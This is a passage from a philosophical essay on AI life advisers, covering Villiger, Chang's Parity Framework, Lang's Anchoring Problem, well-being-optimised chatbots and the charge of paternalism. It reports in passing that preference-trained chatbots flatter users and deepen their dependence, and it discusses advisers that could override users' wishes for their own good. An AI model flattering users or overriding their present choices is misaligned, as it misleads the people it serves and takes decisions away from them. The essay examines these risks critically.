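Villiger's third category is the transformative choice, such as having a first child. He argues that AI can't make these choices rational, because it can't tell the person what the new life would be worth to her. He tests this against the personalised patient preference predictor, a tool proposed in medical ethics by Brian Earp and colleagues. It would use a patient's emails, blog posts and similar records to predict which treatment she would want if she could no longer speak for herself.

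A similar system could consider how often a childless woman watches videos of babies and what she writes about parenthood in her diary. But Villiger points out that these facts can't be used to predict anything without a generalisation, such as that people who watch more of these videos enjoy parenthood more. If the generalisation comes from other people, he says, the predicted values are theirs. If it comes from her own past, it isn't about parenthood, which she has never experienced.

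The first half of this dilemma seems to dismiss other parents' reports too quickly. If those parents resemble her, their reports are evidence about her own prospects, as they were for Anne, who dreaded having a child. In the second half, Villiger asks why writing warmly about parenthood should predict its value to someone who can't know that value. It might not, but researchers could find out by collecting what people wrote before they had children and asking them about their lives afterwards. Where the two methods disagreed, researchers could check which had predicted better.

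Villiger adds that even accurate predictions wouldn't settle Pettigrew's question of how much weight to give her present self and her future one.

But some choices don't depend on the weights. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that she rates a childless life at 7 and always would, and that her present self rates a parent's life at 5. If the machine predicts that as a parent she would rate it at 8, the better choice depends on the weights. If it predicts 3, the parent's life is worth 5*w* + 3(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight of her present self. That is at most 5, so staying childless is better on every weighting. It would still be better if the prediction were 3 points too low.

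Villiger concludes that AI won't enable a person to determine the rational choice if her values don't already let her do so without it. This is too strong, because an accurate prediction could rule out a life that both her present and future selves would rate poorly. It couldn't settle the cases where those selves disagree about which life is better, which are the cases that make parenthood philosophically difficult. Nobody has shown that a machine can make such predictions accurately. The Fragile Families Challenge's forecasts of children's grades and families' hardship were much too rough.

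Some developers hope that people could instead talk to simulations of their future selves. A developer could train a chatbot on a woman's personal data, adjust it to simulate the effects of having a child, and let her talk to it. Villiger replies that the chatbot would never have been a parent, and he doubts that talking to it would help her more than talking to a real parent who used to resemble her. How parenthood changes her will also depend on the child, whom the simulation would have to invent.

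### Returning the hard choices

If a machine can't settle a choice between law and music, it could at least flag this and leave the choice to the person. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* proposes designing machines to do so. Most systems can recommend one option, recommend the other or treat the two as equal, and Chang wants to add a fourth result, "hard choice". She expects machines to make more and more decisions for people. She thinks it is too late to keep them as mere aids, so we should concentrate on making them useful and safe.

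Chang's workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025) sets out the design, which she calls the Parity Framework. She thinks current systems go wrong both by leaving no room for parity and by pursuing values through stand-ins that aren't values. Amazon once built a recruiting program that looked for applicants who resembled its successful employees. Most of those employees were men, so the program marked down applications that mentioned women's chess clubs. A life adviser that aimed at a high income could fail in a similar way. Chang would give the machine value judgements, such as that a job is creative or a colleague is loyal, taken from reliable judges or inferred from what people say. For whole lives, this raises the problem of Pat and Lee again, since thoughtful judges disagree about how good a life of surfing is.

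When the machine reports a hard choice, the person can commit to a feature of one option or drift into one of the options. In the example of achievement and companionship, suppose the machine gives achievement between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight. Life A, which has more achievement, beats life B only if achievement gets more than 5/9 of the weight (about 56 per cent), so the machine reports a hard choice. If the woman commits to achievement, the machine makes the smallest change that puts A first. It raises the bottom of the range to just above 5/9.

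This also affects later choices. Suppose life D scores 8 for achievement and 4 for companionship, and life E scores 4 and 8. D is better if achievement gets more than half of the weight. Before she committed, this would have been another hard choice, but now the machine recommends D. Chang thinks this is correct if the commitment is real, because the woman's values have changed. If she only pretended to commit, the recommendation would keep her from seeing that the choice is still hard. The machine also can't replace her commitment with a prediction of what she would commit to, since only an actual commitment changes what she has reason to do. If she drifts into A, the machine records that she chose it but doesn't change the weights.

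The woman may have committed herself to achievement in one career without meaning to favour it in every choice. She may also withdraw the commitment later, and then the machine will be wrong until she tells it. A more basic difficulty is that a range of weights can represent ignorance or vagueness as easily as parity. Chang accepts that her mathematics would allow these other interpretations, and thinks the design could be useful even if she is wrong about parity. But the woman needs to know which interpretation applies, because if she only lacks information about orchestras, she should get it before committing herself to anything.

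Chang and Villiger also disagree about people who don't want to commit. Villiger says a drifter could let an AI system choose for her, as if by tossing a coin. Chang holds that nothing about two options on a par ever justifies tossing a coin between them, although an outside reason, such as being in a hurry, might. In her view, even a drifter chooses an option for reasons that count in its favour.

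Chang accepts that consulting people will make such systems slow, and thinks AI is less suitable for fields with more hard choices. She also recommends a separate small model for each set of situations where the same values matter, such as one for hiring in factories and another for hiring in universities. A choice between whole lives involves nearly every value a person has, so it is poorly suited to a small model.

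### An adviser that argues back

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) wants the machine to take part in the person's reasoning before she decides. His adviser would use interviews, questionnaires and perhaps records of her behaviour to build one model of her as she is and another of the person she wants to become. Its advice would aim to bring her closer to being that person.

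Suppose the clarinettist tells her adviser that she wants to play professionally. A year later she has stopped practising, and when the adviser mentions the orchestra, she says she doesn't care about music. The adviser's model of her may have been wrong from the start, she may have changed, or she may still care and be making excuses because practising is hard. The adviser may hold her to a life she has outgrown if it insists on her old goal, or help her give up something she still wants if it accepts whatever she says. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

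Lang proposes that she and the adviser reason it out together. The adviser might ask whether she ever wanted to be a musician, what she felt when it mentioned practising, and whether she has overcome similar doubts before. A sudden, large and poorly explained change needs more justification than a small one. If she feels that she is betraying herself, she may be making excuses, but if the old ambition feels like somebody else's, she has probably changed. Lang admits that these signs can mislead. If the conversation doesn't settle the matter, the adviser should leave its models as they are and wait for more evidence.

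By default, the adviser supports the values the user endorses on reflection, but it has to remain open to other values. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. An adviser that held Huck to his considered principles would have told him to turn Jim in.

Lang's method is better at detecting whether someone's values have changed than whether they have improved. He allows that a transformative experience can justify a radical change, so a new mother could cite her child to explain her new priorities. But Bob could equally cite the videos that converted him to conspiracy theories. Lang asks users to justify only their claim that their aspirations have changed, not the aspirations themselves. The adviser tells a person what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be, which makes it a practical counterpart to Railton's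 informed adviser. It would help her even if she wished to be someone who counts grass.

He expects scrutiny to weaken bad values, and he thinks people who try to live by them are more likely to give them up once they fail. This is plausible for values that rest on mistakes, but less so for values that bring success to the people who hold them.

### Training for well-being

Developers usually train chatbots by asking people which of two replies they prefer, then making replies like it more likely. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that this rewards pleasing people in the moment. A woman who keeps asking whether a date who has gone quiet is still interested will like being told that he is probably just busy. That answer may be reasonable the first time, but after several weeks it can stop her from facing the truth.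 In support, Anderson and colleagues cite the British trial and Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that flattering models made people more dependent on them and less willing to act for the good of others.

They want companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her or a coach that challenges her. Developers would train and test the mode on what happens after the conversation, such as whether people feel less regret, see their situation more clearly or make progress towards their goals. Collecting these results takes time, so they would also reward single replies that help someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view, provided researchers first check that such replies lead to better results.

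Regret is a risky target, as Parfit's evening with *King Lear* showed. A model trained to minimise regret might recommend choices that people come to approve of whatever happens, such as having a child, or it might lower its users' expectations. Progress towards goals has the opposite weakness, since it rewards whatever goals the person already has. Using several measures helps only if someone decides how much each one counts. Anderson and colleagues don't commit to any one theory of well-being, but their training targets would still have to favour some goods over others.

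*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes a broader research programme. It compares AI safety to psychology when the field studied mainly mental illness, and argues that preventing harm isn't enough to help people live well. AI systems should also support flourishing, it argues, while remaining safe. The paper uses "flourishing" to cover health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. Because these ingredients can vary between people and cultures, it proposes that individuals and communities decide which version a system pursues.

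These proposals would give the clarinettist different kinds of help:

| Proposal | What she gets if she can't choose between law and music | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | A report that the choice is hard, and an invitation to commit herself | The machine mistakes missing information for parity |
| Lang | Questions about who she wants to be and whether her behaviour fits | It holds her to an old ambition or accepts an excuse |
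| Anderson and colleagues | A coach trained on how earlier users fared | It favours choices that people merely get used to |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Support for the kind of flourishing she has chosen | Her own idea of flourishing may favour both careers |

### The charge of paternalism

A machine that pursues people's well-being may override their wishes for their own good, a danger Laukkonen and colleagues raise themselves. A system could contain hidden assumptions about the good life, push everyone towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. They respond by distinguishing guidance that a person has agreed to from goals that someone else imposes on her. People who want a system that just follows instructions should be able to have one.

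Anderson and colleagues answer the charge similarly. Users choose the model's role and can overrule it or switch it off, and the model briefly explains any disagreement by referring to their own goals or the evidence. The researchers concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because default settings and labels still steer people, and they want someone to audit those too. Lang adds that an adviser with no influence would be useless, and that advertisers, friends and political campaigns already influence people. His adviser would use only mild forms of influence unless the user asked for more. He also admits that it is hard to give informed consent to a personalised adviser when nobody can predict exactly how it will behave.

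These replies work well against coercion but less well against quiet influence. The freedom to overrule an adviser protects people only if they use it when they should, and three quarters of the participants in the British trial followed the advice after a single conversation. That isn't evidence of manipulation, since most of the advice was harmless and some was probably good. But a little personal data seems to have made people slightly more likely to follow the advice, and the advisers in these proposals would have far more such data.

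In Chang's design, the person keeps her authority over hard choices but may lose it over the rest. If the machine wrongly classifies the choice between law and music as easy, it will pick one for her. To keep control, she would also need to be able to reopen the choices the machine classifies as easy.

A person also gives consent at a particular time, and may later want something else. Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If she can overrule it whenever she likes, it can't do what she asked, but if she can't, it is enforcing her earlier wishes against her present ones. For a diet, a compromise such as a day's delay might satisfy both. It is much harder to find one for a woman who made her adviser promise at 20 to keep her in music and who wants to leave at 35.
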